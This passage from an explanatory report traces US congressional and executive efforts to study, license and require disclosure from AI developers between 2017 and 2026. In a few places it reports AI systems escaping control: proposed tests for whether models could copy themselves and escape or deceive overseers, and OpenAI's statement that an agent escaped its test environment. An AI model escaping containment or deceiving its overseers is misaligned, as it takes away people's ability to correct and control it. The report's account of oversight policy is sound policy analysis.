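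Supporters also hoped that expert bodies could bring the parties together, since a commission with members from each can give them a common set of facts and a text that neither side wrote. A mistaken report also does little harm compared with a mistaken statute, which binds companies until Congress passes another one. But the argument assumes that waiting does little harm. Musk had told the governors in 2017 that reacting to AI after the harm had occurred would be too late. If he was right, the years a commission takes are a drawback.

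### The FUTURE of AI Act

Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Ed Markey introduced the FUTURE of AI Act on 12 December 2017. John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, led the House version. The country had "no federal policy towards AI", according to Cantwell's office in *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017), and no part of the government was in charge of it. The bill as introduced stopped short of ordering action or setting policy, as Axios' *Senator wants administration to reckon with A.I* had noted of an earlier draft.

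Under the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, the Secretary of Commerce would set up an advisory committee with 19 voting members. The Secretary would choose them with advice from the senior Republican and senior Democrat on each of the Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce Committees. Five members would come from universities or research, six from industry, six from civil society and two from labour organisations. Private donors could cover up to half of the committee's spending, and the bill did not bar AI companies from donating.

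The committee would have 540 days from enactment to report to the Secretary and Congress, and the Secretary would then have 90 days to add recommendations. If the bill had become law the day it was introduced, the report would have been due in June 2019, five months after that Congress ended.

The bill defined artificial general intelligence as a "notional future" system whose apparently intelligent behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's "across the range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors". The committee was to advise on the development of both such systems and narrow ones, such as programs that translate or play games. Its list of required studies covered investment, jobs, bias, ethics, privacy and the government's own use of AI, but did not mention loss of control over an advanced system or catastrophe of any kind. The item closest to regulating companies was whether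 AI was outpacing consumer protection laws.

Musk had asked for an agency that would first gain insight into AI development and then make rules. The bill's committee could have provided some of that insight, but it could only hold hearings and receive evidence, and would have had no power to compel companies to provide information. Altman had wanted companies to periodically show regulators what their systems could do, and to work under safeguards once a project passed a certain checkpoint, but the bill placed no requirements on companies.

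Ryan Calo, who had himself proposed an advisory body in 2014, called the bill thoughtful and timely. R Street Institute praised the sponsors' moderation but doubted that a committee with five academics could cover more than a dozen subjects in 18 months. It preferred specialised committees in separate agencies and suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had once given Congress in-house technical advice.

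Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, announced a rival plan on the same day. The Hill's *Lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI legislation* described it as an independent commission to help the agencies already dealing with AI. The R Street Institute thought even this might be politically impossible because industry groups and the right would resist a new agency. Congress did not enact the plan, and Schatz returned to the idea in 2023, when he supported Lieu's commission.

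The House sent its version of the FUTURE of AI Act to six committees. ProPublica's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) lists no major action on the Senate version after the day it was introduced. Both versions expired when the congressional term ended in January 2019.

### Two studies that became law

Congress created an expert body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, through the annual defence act in 2018. Congress and the executive branch nominated its 15 members, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its instructions, set out in its *Final Report*, covered national competitiveness, investment, the workforce, ethics and the risks of military use.

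The commission published its conclusions in a 751-page report in March 2021. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition* (2021) summarises the central warning that the government lacked both the organisation and the resources to win a technology competition against a committed rival. The commissioners wanted annual spending on AI research to rise to as much as $40 billion within five years. They also wanted the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies to publish assessments of the risks and effects of the AI they used. They wanted outside centres to test national security systems that could affect Americans.

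These safeguards resemble what later bills would require of AI companies, but the commission meant them for the government. NSCAI's chapter on rights, *Upholding Democratic Values*, covers how officials use AI to watch borders, gather intelligence and police the country. Davis Wright Tremaine thought other policymakers might extend the same tools to private companies. The commission recommended little about controlling those companies, which is unsurprising given its instructions.

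The way the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence worked supports the case for studying AI first better than its conclusions do. The commissioners agreed on the whole report across party lines. They sent Congress recommendations throughout their work, with draft legislative text so that members could act on them quickly. Congress included several of these in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 before the commission released its final report.

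That defence act also contained the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Washington think tank CNAS (2020) called the initiative act the nearest thing to a national AI strategy that Congress had formally endorsed. It created an advisory committee like the one the FUTURE of AI Act had proposed three years earlier.

For companies, the Initiative Act's most important provision directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards, to write a risk management framework for AI. According to *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*, NIST would consult industry, and the framework would be voluntary. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* lists a firmer measure elsewhere in the defence act, though it affected only companies that sold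 to the Pentagon. It ordered the Pentagon to take steps to ensure that the AI it bought had been developed ethically and responsibly.

### The National AI Commission Act

Lieu, Buck and the California Democrat Anna Eshoo introduced the *National AI Commission Act* in June 2023, almost seven months after ChatGPT's public release. The earlier study bills had left open whether AI companies needed regulation at all. This bill assumed they did, and asked the commission to recommend a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework".

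The bill included several rules to keep the commission balanced. Each party would choose 10 of the 20 members. The four party leaders in the House and Senate would each appoint three members, and the President would appoint the other eight, including four from lists provided by the opposing party's leaders in Congress. Members from any single background, such as industry or computer science, could not make up a majority.

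An interim report with proposals for any urgent regulation would be due six months after the last appointment, and the final report six months after that. If Congress had passed the bill on the day it was introduced, members would have had recommendations for binding rules by about August 2024. The sponsors also expected to be accused of delay, and the bill's opening section states that it should not prevent Congress from passing any legislation it thought necessary in the meantime.

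The bill's supporters wanted it for different reasons. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, praised policymakers for understanding AI "before considering how it might be regulated". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, compared the danger of advanced AI to that of nuclear weapons and pandemics, and saw the commission as a step toward a central authority over such systems. The two groups would probably have disagreed once the commission reported.

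Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023) said the National AI Commission Act would "punt" comprehensive regulation to the executive branch, although the bill's text placed the commission in the legislative branch. The bill never reached a committee vote. LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) shows only its introduction and its referral to the House science committee.

### Schumer's forums and the Senate roadmap

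Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Senate majority leader, tried to educate the whole chamber. He announced a set of principles in June 2023 and argued that ordinary committee hearings could not prepare senators for such a complex subject. He formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with Young, the Republican Mike Rounds and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. The group held three briefings that summer and nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn. More than 150 experts took part.

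Critics said industry dominated the forums, and the participant lists support this more for some sessions than for others. About half of the 31 people at the first forum came from technology companies, including Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The workforce forum had 15 participants, including five union officials and four company representatives.

The group published a 31-page roadmap, not a bill, on 15 May 2024. Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024), in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released*, noted that it did not contemplate a comprehensive AI law. The senators encouraged companies to test their systems and to hold back any that could not meet industry standards. They left committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release and whether developers needed new liability rules. They also wanted at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and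 development, a figure they took from the national security commission.

Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected responses to the roadmap in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* and found those from civil society almost uniformly negative. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said the roadmap was more like a treadmill. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who ran the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wrote that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic". They argued that Congress already had a great deal of evidence and that the forums had diverted the momentum for regulation into a private process. They wanted companies to be required to show that a product was safe before releasing it.

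According to Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, Schumer replied that he had meant the roadmap to inform the committees, never to produce legislation itself. He hoped the committees would write bipartisan bills that could pass by the end of the year. This was a retreat, since Covington had reported the previous October that Schumer expected to draft legislation within a few months. Committees approved some AI bills in 2024, but none that would have placed safety duties on frontier developers became law.

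### The House task force

The House began its own study in February 2024. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, each appointed twelve members to a task force (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, with Lieu as co-chair. The task force published dozens of recommendations on 17 December, with only a few working days left in that Congress. NOTUS judged quick action unlikely in *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*.

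The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, said in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) that the task force's findings closely matched its own preference for rules that vary by industry and degree of risk. Such rules mostly apply to particular uses of AI and leave frontier developers without a dedicated regulator.

The two leaders of the task force disagreed once there was draft legislation to consider. When Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated the Great American AI Act in June 2026, Lieu opposed it. He and two colleagues said in the Office of Ted Lieu's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment". By then Lieu was co-chair of another study group, this one made up only of Democrats, which Route Fifty's *New House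 commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025) reported would meet throughout 2026. In July, before the group had finished, he sponsored his own bill, the AI Kill Switch Act.

### Delay or groundwork

Much in this record supports the charge that studying AI served to delay regulating it. In 2017 the sponsors of the FUTURE of AI Act wrote a definition of artificial general intelligence. In 2024, after a national security commission, an advisory committee and nine forums, the Senate roadmap encouraged committees to "better define AGI" and to estimate how likely it was. Business groups wary of new rules welcomed several of the study efforts, as one would expect if they saw reports as a substitute for laws.

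It is harder to show that study prevented a law. Between 2017 and 2021 no bill to regulate developers of advanced AI was close to passing, so there was little for a commission to delay. Senators also didn't have to wait for Schumer, since Blumenthal and Hawley published their licensing framework in September 2023, days before the first forum. But Schumer controlled the Senate's calendar, and his promise of his own legislation gave other senators a reason to hold theirs back. The charge that study delayed legislation is therefore most plausible for the forums, though the record better supports the claim that they had this effect than the claim that Schumer intended it.

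Defenders of the study-first approach can point to CAISI's testing of AI models. Congress gave NIST responsibility for AI risk in the 2021 defence act, and NIST published its voluntary framework in January 2023. When the Biden administration wanted a testing body later that year, it placed the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, which already had staff and working relationships with the companies. The Senate roadmap then supported funding for the institute, and the Trump administration kept it but renamed it CAISI. Without the earlier work, the government would probably have had to build a testing body from scratch after the most capable models were on sale.

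This defence is stronger for the 2021 statute than for the forums, because the administration had announced the institute before the forums ended and six months before the roadmap appeared. The groundwork also gave CAISI no power to make a company submit a model. Cantwell and Young, who had sponsored the 2017 study bill, tried to put voluntary standards and testing into law with the Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024. A committee approved it that summer, but it expired in January 2025.

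## The case for a federal licence

CAISI can test only the models that companies choose to give it. Supporters of a federal licence want to make testing a condition of release, and some would require permission even to train a model. A licence would shift the burden of proof to the company, which would have to show that its model is safe enough before releasing it. Under most safety laws, a product goes on sale first and the government has to show that it is dangerous.

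### Why ask for permission first

The argument for a federal licence begins with harms that nobody can undo. A carmaker can recall a car with faulty brakes, and a court can make the company pay the people it hurt. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If a model helped someone spread a new disease, compensation would come too late for most victims, and the developer probably could not afford it.

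Outsiders also know much less about a new model than its developer does. Altman (2023) wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. No law gave officials a say in whether the results were good enough. Three years later, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked for binding government standards and independent evaluations, though not for a licence by name.

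Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the fullest early case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They pointed out that a model can develop dangerous abilities its developer didn't expect, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model already in use, and that abilities spread quickly through copying and theft. A rule that applies only after release may therefore come too late. They discussed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, alongside giving a supervisory authority the power to penalise companies.

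Supporters add that the United States already licenses other dangerous technologies. An aircraft maker needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a new design before airlines can carry passengers in it. A power company needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission to build and run a reactor. Tutt's 2016 proposal for an "FDA for algorithms" made the comparison with medicines. All three comparisons have the same weakness, because engineers can say in advance what load a wing must bear, but nobody has an equivalent figure for a language model. Supporters can answer that aviation standards were also crude at first and improved because inspectors had the authority to demand evidence.

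A simple inequality shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *p* be the chance that a new model is capable of causing a disaster, *H* the cost of that disaster, *r* the share of dangerous models that a review would catch, and *D* the average cost of reviewing a model, including the benefits people lose while they wait or when officials wrongly refuse a safe one. A licence is worth having when

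*p × r × H > D*.

Suppose a review costs $200 million in fees and delay and has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous model, and that catching one prevents a $100 billion disaster. The licence then pays for itself if more than one model in 250 is dangerous. Supporters focus on the damage from a disaster, which they think could be far greater than $100 billion. Critics mostly dispute the catch rate, because a poor test catches little, and the cost of delay, because a few months is a long time in this industry.

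### From Yang's campaign to the Senate hearing

Andrew Yang, a businessman who sought the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, proposed a Department of Technology with its own Cabinet secretary and headquarters in Silicon Valley. It would have started with AI, assessing risks and writing guidance with companies and Congress, but Yang did not propose a licence.

Ted Lieu, one of the few members of Congress with a computer science degree, called for a dedicated AI agency in a *New York Times* essay in January 2023. He argued that Congress could not write a separate law for every use of AI, but that an agency could employ experts, move faster and reverse its own mistakes. He suggested that a commission first work out how to design the agency, and in June he introduced a bill to create that commission.

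A federal licence for AI got its first prominent hearing in Congress on 16 May 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican. Blumenthal began by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had drafted the words, according to the law firm Crowell. The recording, transcribed in full in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), warned of what happens "when technology outpaces regulation".

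Altman, by then the chief executive of OpenAI, gave senators a three-part plan. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could take the licence away. It would also set safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit whether each model met the standards. The plan was much firmer than his 2015 proposal, which asked only for safeguards past an unspecified checkpoint.

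Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of OpenAI, agreed with Altman that AI needed a regulator. Marcus wanted it to review the safety of products before wide release, keep monitoring them afterwards, and have the power to recall them. Both men preferred an international body. The Associated Press (2023) reported that Altman took the United Nations' nuclear agency as his example, while Marcus compared the regulator to the FDA.

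Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed. She asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. Under her approach, the same model might face no special rules in a video game and strict ones in hiring. When Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pressed her on a new agency, she preferred to build on existing authorities. Her approach suits harms that arise in an identifiable business, such as a bank's unfair refusal to lend. It does much less about the harms that supporters of a licence fear most, such as cyberattacks, because the people planning them do not belong to a regulated trade and will not comply with requirements such as impact assessments.

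The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who liked the idea of an agency. Hawley was more doubtful. He told the witnesses that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and asked why Congress should not simply let injured people sue. Four months later he backed a licensing plan that included both an agency and a right to sue.

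### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework on 8 September 2023. It was about a page long and covered five subjects, including licensing, export controls and the protection of children.

1. *Registration.* Two groups of companies would have to register with a new independent oversight body: those developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", with GPT-4 as the example, and those developing models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition.
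2. *Conditions.* To hold a licence, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents.
3. *Audits.* The oversight body could audit any company seeking a licence.
4. *Enforcement.* The body could take action against companies whose models breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other recognised harms, and victims could sue. The senators suggested that state attorneys general might share the power to enforce the rules. They also wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230, which shields online services from most liability for users' posts, does not cover AI.
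5. *Conflicts of interest.* The body's staff would be subject to strong rules on conflicts of interest, to limit capture by the industry and the movement of people between the regulator and the companies.

Developers would also have had to disclose essential information about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety to its users and to companies deploying it, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2023).

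The outline did not settle the hardest question, which was what test result would justify refusing a licence. Although its heading referred to a licensing regime, a company could meet the main requirement by registering and keeping certain programmes in place. The outline also had no compute threshold, and because it covered high-risk uses, it would have applied to small firms that sold products such as face-matching software and trained no large models.

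CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, argued that someone had to define safety, responsibility and harm before the government could license developers properly. It offered its work on cataloguing AI incidents as a starting point.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, praised the framework at a hearing that September and supported licences for the most capable models. No bill based on the whole framework followed.

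### Other designs for a regulator

Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, had proposed a different kind of regulator in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. His Digital Platform Commission Act would have created a five-member commission to write rules for online platforms, with stricter rules for the most important platforms. Bennet reintroduced it two days after the May 2023 hearing, with Welch as co-sponsor, and widened the definition of a platform to include services whose content comes mainly from algorithms. The commission could have made and enforced rules on AI products, but companies would not have needed its permission to release them.

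Graham and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act in July 2023. Their bill would have required the largest platforms to hold a licence to operate, which they could lose for repeated and serious lawbreaking. Because the requirement depended on the size of a company's platform, a dominant search engine would have needed a licence even if it used no advanced AI, while a laboratory with a dangerous model and few customers might not have.

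The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill in April 2024 that went much further than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. It sorted AI systems into tiers of concern. Developers in the upper tiers would have needed a permit from a new federal agency both to train a system and to release it. The agency would also have tracked large holdings of AI chips and had emergency powers to stop dangerous work. The bill included a short exemption form for makers of ordinary products such as fraud detectors and self-driving cars.

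The framework had largely not addressed the risk that an AI model could be stolen, or escape its developer's control, before anyone applied to release it. The model bill addressed that risk earlier by requiring a permit to train. Officials would then have to judge a system that does not yet exist, using forecasts of what it will be able to do.

In December 2024, Senators Mitt Romney and Jack Reed introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have set up a review office in the Commerce Department. The bill covered only a few extreme dangers, mainly cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

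### Testing at the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. They no longer asked for a new oversight body or used the word "licence". Instead, the Secretary of Energy would set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The Department of Energy was a reasonable choice because the national laboratories it runs to maintain the country's nuclear weapons have supercomputers and scientists with security clearances.

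The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* covers AI systems that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The reasons it gives include risks to national security, public safety, competition, civil liberties and labour markets. Its testing programme would estimate how likely a system is to cause a serious incident, for example by escaping human control, helping an enemy build weapons or deceiving the people in charge of it. Some of this testing would be classified, according to the act's entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The programme would also try to break through a model's safeguards, using methods at least as strong as those of real attackers.

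Developers would have to take part. On request, they would give the department materials that could include a model's code, weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A company could not deploy its system until it had complied. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the fine for breaking the rules at $1 million a day or more.

But the act doesn't require models to pass the tests. A developer that joined the programme and handed over what the department wanted would have met its obligations, even if its model performed alarmingly. The blog Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) similarly observed that the bill gives the department no actual power to oversee developers. The blog still called it "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of the compulsory disclosure and the fines, and said it was certain to grow into active regulation.

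The sponsors appear to have intended something like that. According to BillTrack50, the Secretary would send Congress detailed recommendations for federal oversight every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This is a practical answer to CSET's 2023 objection, because officials would learn what dangerous behaviour looks like before Congress decided what to prohibit. The drawback is that a dangerous model could reach the public in the meantime with the government's knowledge. The idea has at least one other Republican supporter, Sen. Blackburn, whose office produced a draft that includes an evaluation programme with the same name and mandatory participation.

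### Approval before release in the MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act of December 2026 would require approval before a model is released, which Hashim and colleagues described as a full licensing regime. It includes the power to refuse approval, which Hawley and Blumenthal had left out. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the evaluations and could block dangerous models, but independent verification organisations would do the testing.

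Schiff (2026) had explained his reasons three months earlier in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He wrote that Congress had let technology companies regulate themselves on social media and foreign interference, and had failed both times. He found the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies promising, but thought only legislation could impose them on companies that did not volunteer. He also wrote that a law should not lock in monopolies or bypass important state laws, and that the country should not lose ground to China.

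The bill is stricter about release than the FRONTIER Act, which relies on audits and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would go further and have government evaluators test models before companies use them internally. The ARI letter raised concerns about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models, and a licence that applies only at release would not have prevented those incidents.

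| Proposal | What it covers | Who checks | What a company needs before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Platform Commission Act (2022, 2023) | Online platforms | New commission | No permission, but it must follow the commission's rules |
| Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act (2023) | The largest online platforms | New commission | A licence for the company, with no approval of individual models |
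| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | General-purpose models and high-risk uses | New independent body | Registration and a licence with conditions |
| Center for AI Policy model bill (2024) | Advanced AI systems, in tiers | New federal agency | A permit to train and a permit to release |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Participation in testing, with no pass mark |
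| MONITOR Act (2026) | Advanced AI models | Private verifiers under a Commerce Department regulator | Approval of the model |

### Objections and replies

Blumenthal himself warned at the 2023 hearing that Congress could create ten new agencies, but if they lacked money and scientific expertise, the companies would "run circles around them". The Risk Evaluation Act provides no new funding. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found the same weakness in a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would bind them only as far as the agency had the staff and tools to finish evaluations on time.

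One reply is that the government could license private verifiers to do the testing. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that extra money for CAISI would not be enough because adequate tests do not exist yet, and that a market of verifiers might invent better ones. The MONITOR Act also uses outside verifiers. The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning about delegating safety checks. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft, and two crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Verifiers from outside the company are an improvement, but the regulator still needs enough expertise to recognise a bad report.

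The constitutional objection is that a licence to release a model is a licence to publish. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before someone speaks. In the 1990s the government required an export licence from Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that this violated the First Amendment. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules.

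Supporters reply that they want to regulate what a model can do, not the ideas it expresses. Two rulings give them some support. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at the program's function. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, declined to treat its chatbot's output as protected speech. Whether a licence survived a court challenge would probably depend on what it tested for. A licence based on whether a model could help build a weapon would be much easier to defend than one based on misinformation. Courts would also expect quick licensing decisions and a right of appeal.

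Licensing poses a more basic problem for developers who publish their models' weights. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, responded to Anderljung and colleagues in a July 2023 essay. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen and argued that no developer can guarantee what other people will do with it. In his view, a company could meet a strict safety standard only by keeping the model behind its own service, where it could watch every user. The most capable models would then no longer be open, and would belong to governments and a few firms.

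Supporters can accept most of this and still want the licence, because checking a model before release is most valuable when the release cannot be reversed. A regulator could also approve an open release whenever tests showed that the model gave little help with weapons or hacking. These arguments work for American developers, but the licence would not stop a foreign company from posting its weights online, so Americans would have fewer domestic open models and the same foreign ones.

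Hawley worried in 2023 that agencies come under the control of the businesses they supervise, a problem economists call regulatory capture. A licence is especially exposed to it because established companies gain whenever the agency turns a newcomer away. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided from 1938 which airlines could fly which routes, admitted no new major airline to the main national routes in the forty years before deregulation. A licence for AI could keep out newcomers without any corruption, by requiring paperwork that only a very rich company can produce. Marcus warned at the same hearing as Hawley that weak rules could keep out small competitors while achieving little else.

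The drafters have tried several remedies. The framework's conflict-of-interest rules deal with officials who hope for a job in the industry. Compute thresholds exempt companies that cannot afford to train the largest models, although a growing start-up would still need a licence just as it began to compete. In the airline example, the board asked whether the public needed another airline, which gave existing airlines an obvious opening to object. A safety certificate for an aircraft does not depend on that question. A licensing law that limited officials to safety tests would give incumbents fewer grounds to object to new competitors than one that let officials consider the state of the market.

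### Altman's changing position

Much of the suspicion about capture arose because the leading AI company was asking for the licence. Altman told senators in 2023 that oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft (GeekWire, 2023). He also said that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects. His proposal could be read as putting the burden on his own company, or as giving OpenAI a federal seal of approval that later rivals would have to earn.

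Two years later Altman opposed the idea. On 8 May 2025 he told a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on competition with China, chaired by Ted Cruz, that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He now wanted light federal rules that would not slow companies down.

Altman's reversal fits badly with the simplest version of the capture theory, because a company that expected a licence to protect it would have kept asking for one. But OpenAI's circumstances had changed. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong and cheap model in January 2025, and the new Trump administration favoured deregulation. OpenAI may have seen a licence as protection in 2023 but expected it to cause delays by 2025. Altman may also have become more worried about losing to China. His public statements do not show which explanation is correct.

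He changed his position again in the autumn of 2026. In September he told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. On 30 November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Before passing each new capability threshold, a developer would have to show "that sufficient safeguards are in place".

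That requirement resembles a licence, but the post leaves out the licensing authority. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on the limits, but did not say where to set the first one, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the rules. They wanted the first limit to depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. Perplexity tracks general ability, so it could show that a model had become more capable but not whether it could break into a power station.

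Altman and Brockman argued that common rules are needed because careful companies otherwise fall behind. They said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, at "a real competitive cost". Musk made a similar argument to the governors in 2017, and it is a reason to want rules that bind every company. Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the post's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh on the principle but fair about its enforcement. Unless an official can refuse permission, each company still judges its own safeguards. Altman's 2023 plan would have taken that decision away from the companies.

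## The case for disclosure, audits and incident reports

A licensing agency has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Supporters of disclosure would postpone that decision and let companies keep releasing models. In the meantime, they want companies to tell the government how they manage risk, submit to outside audits and report serious accidents. Congress would learn what the companies are doing at fairly low cost.

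Securities law rests on similar reasoning. Since 1933 companies selling shares to the American public have had to publish their accounts and main risks, but federal officials do not decide whether the shares are a good buy. Some states did, and in 1980 Massachusetts stopped its residents from buying Apple's first public shares because officials considered them too risky. An agency that ruled on AI models before it could measure their dangers well might make similar mistakes.

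But an investor who reads about a risk can refuse to buy, while the victims of a cyberattack on a power grid have no such choice. A published warning helps them only if a customer, an insurer, a court or Congress acts on it.

Incident reports have a better precedent in aviation. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes the names and looks for patterns. Regulators usually waive penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. A near miss can reveal the same fault as a crash, before anyone is killed. AI companies could learn from one another's accidents in the same way, but they have reason not to report them, because a report may lead to lawsuits and attention from regulators. Supporters therefore want reporting to be compulsory.

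### From hiring software to foundation models

The earliest of these bills dealt with automated decisions about individual people. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019. Under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would have required companies to assess their high-risk automated systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, for accuracy, bias, privacy and security. The requirement would have applied to companies with more than $50 million in annual receipts, companies holding data on more than a million people or devices, and data brokers.

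Under the 2019 bill, companies would have assessed themselves and could have kept the results secret. The sponsors rewrote it in 2022 to require companies to send the FTC an annual summary and the FTC to publish some of the information. They reintroduced the bill in 2023 and 2025, but no version has become law. All the versions focus on decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and credit, so they would reveal little about whether a general-purpose model could help someone build a weapon.

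In November 2023, John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which sorted systems by use. Companies using "high-impact" systems, such as those that affect access to credit or housing, would have sent annual transparency reports to the Commerce Department. "Critical-impact" systems, such as those that run infrastructure, would have needed a risk assessment before release, and their makers would have certified their own compliance with federal testing standards. The bill cleared committee in July 2024 and expired the following January, when Thune became majority leader and gained control of the Senate's calendar.

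In December 2023, the Democrats Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. A foundation model is trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. Under the bill, the FTC would have written rules on what providers had to publish, including the sources of their training data, each model's known limitations, the computing power used to train it, and its performance on sensitive subjects such as medicine and biology. The bill would have given copyright owners a way to find out whether a company had used their work.

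Beyer and Eshoo set very low thresholds. Their bill covered models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) if the service had more than 30,000 users or produced more than 100,000 outputs a month. A billion-parameter model can run on a laptop. The bill would have applied to many small companies as well as to OpenAI and Google. Such broad coverage is reasonable for copyright but poorly suited to finding the few models that might cause a catastrophe.

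### The 2023 executive order

When Beyer and Eshoo introduced their bill, the Biden administration was already preparing to make the largest developers report to the government. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Companies had to describe their training activities, who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of tests meant to provoke unwanted behavior.

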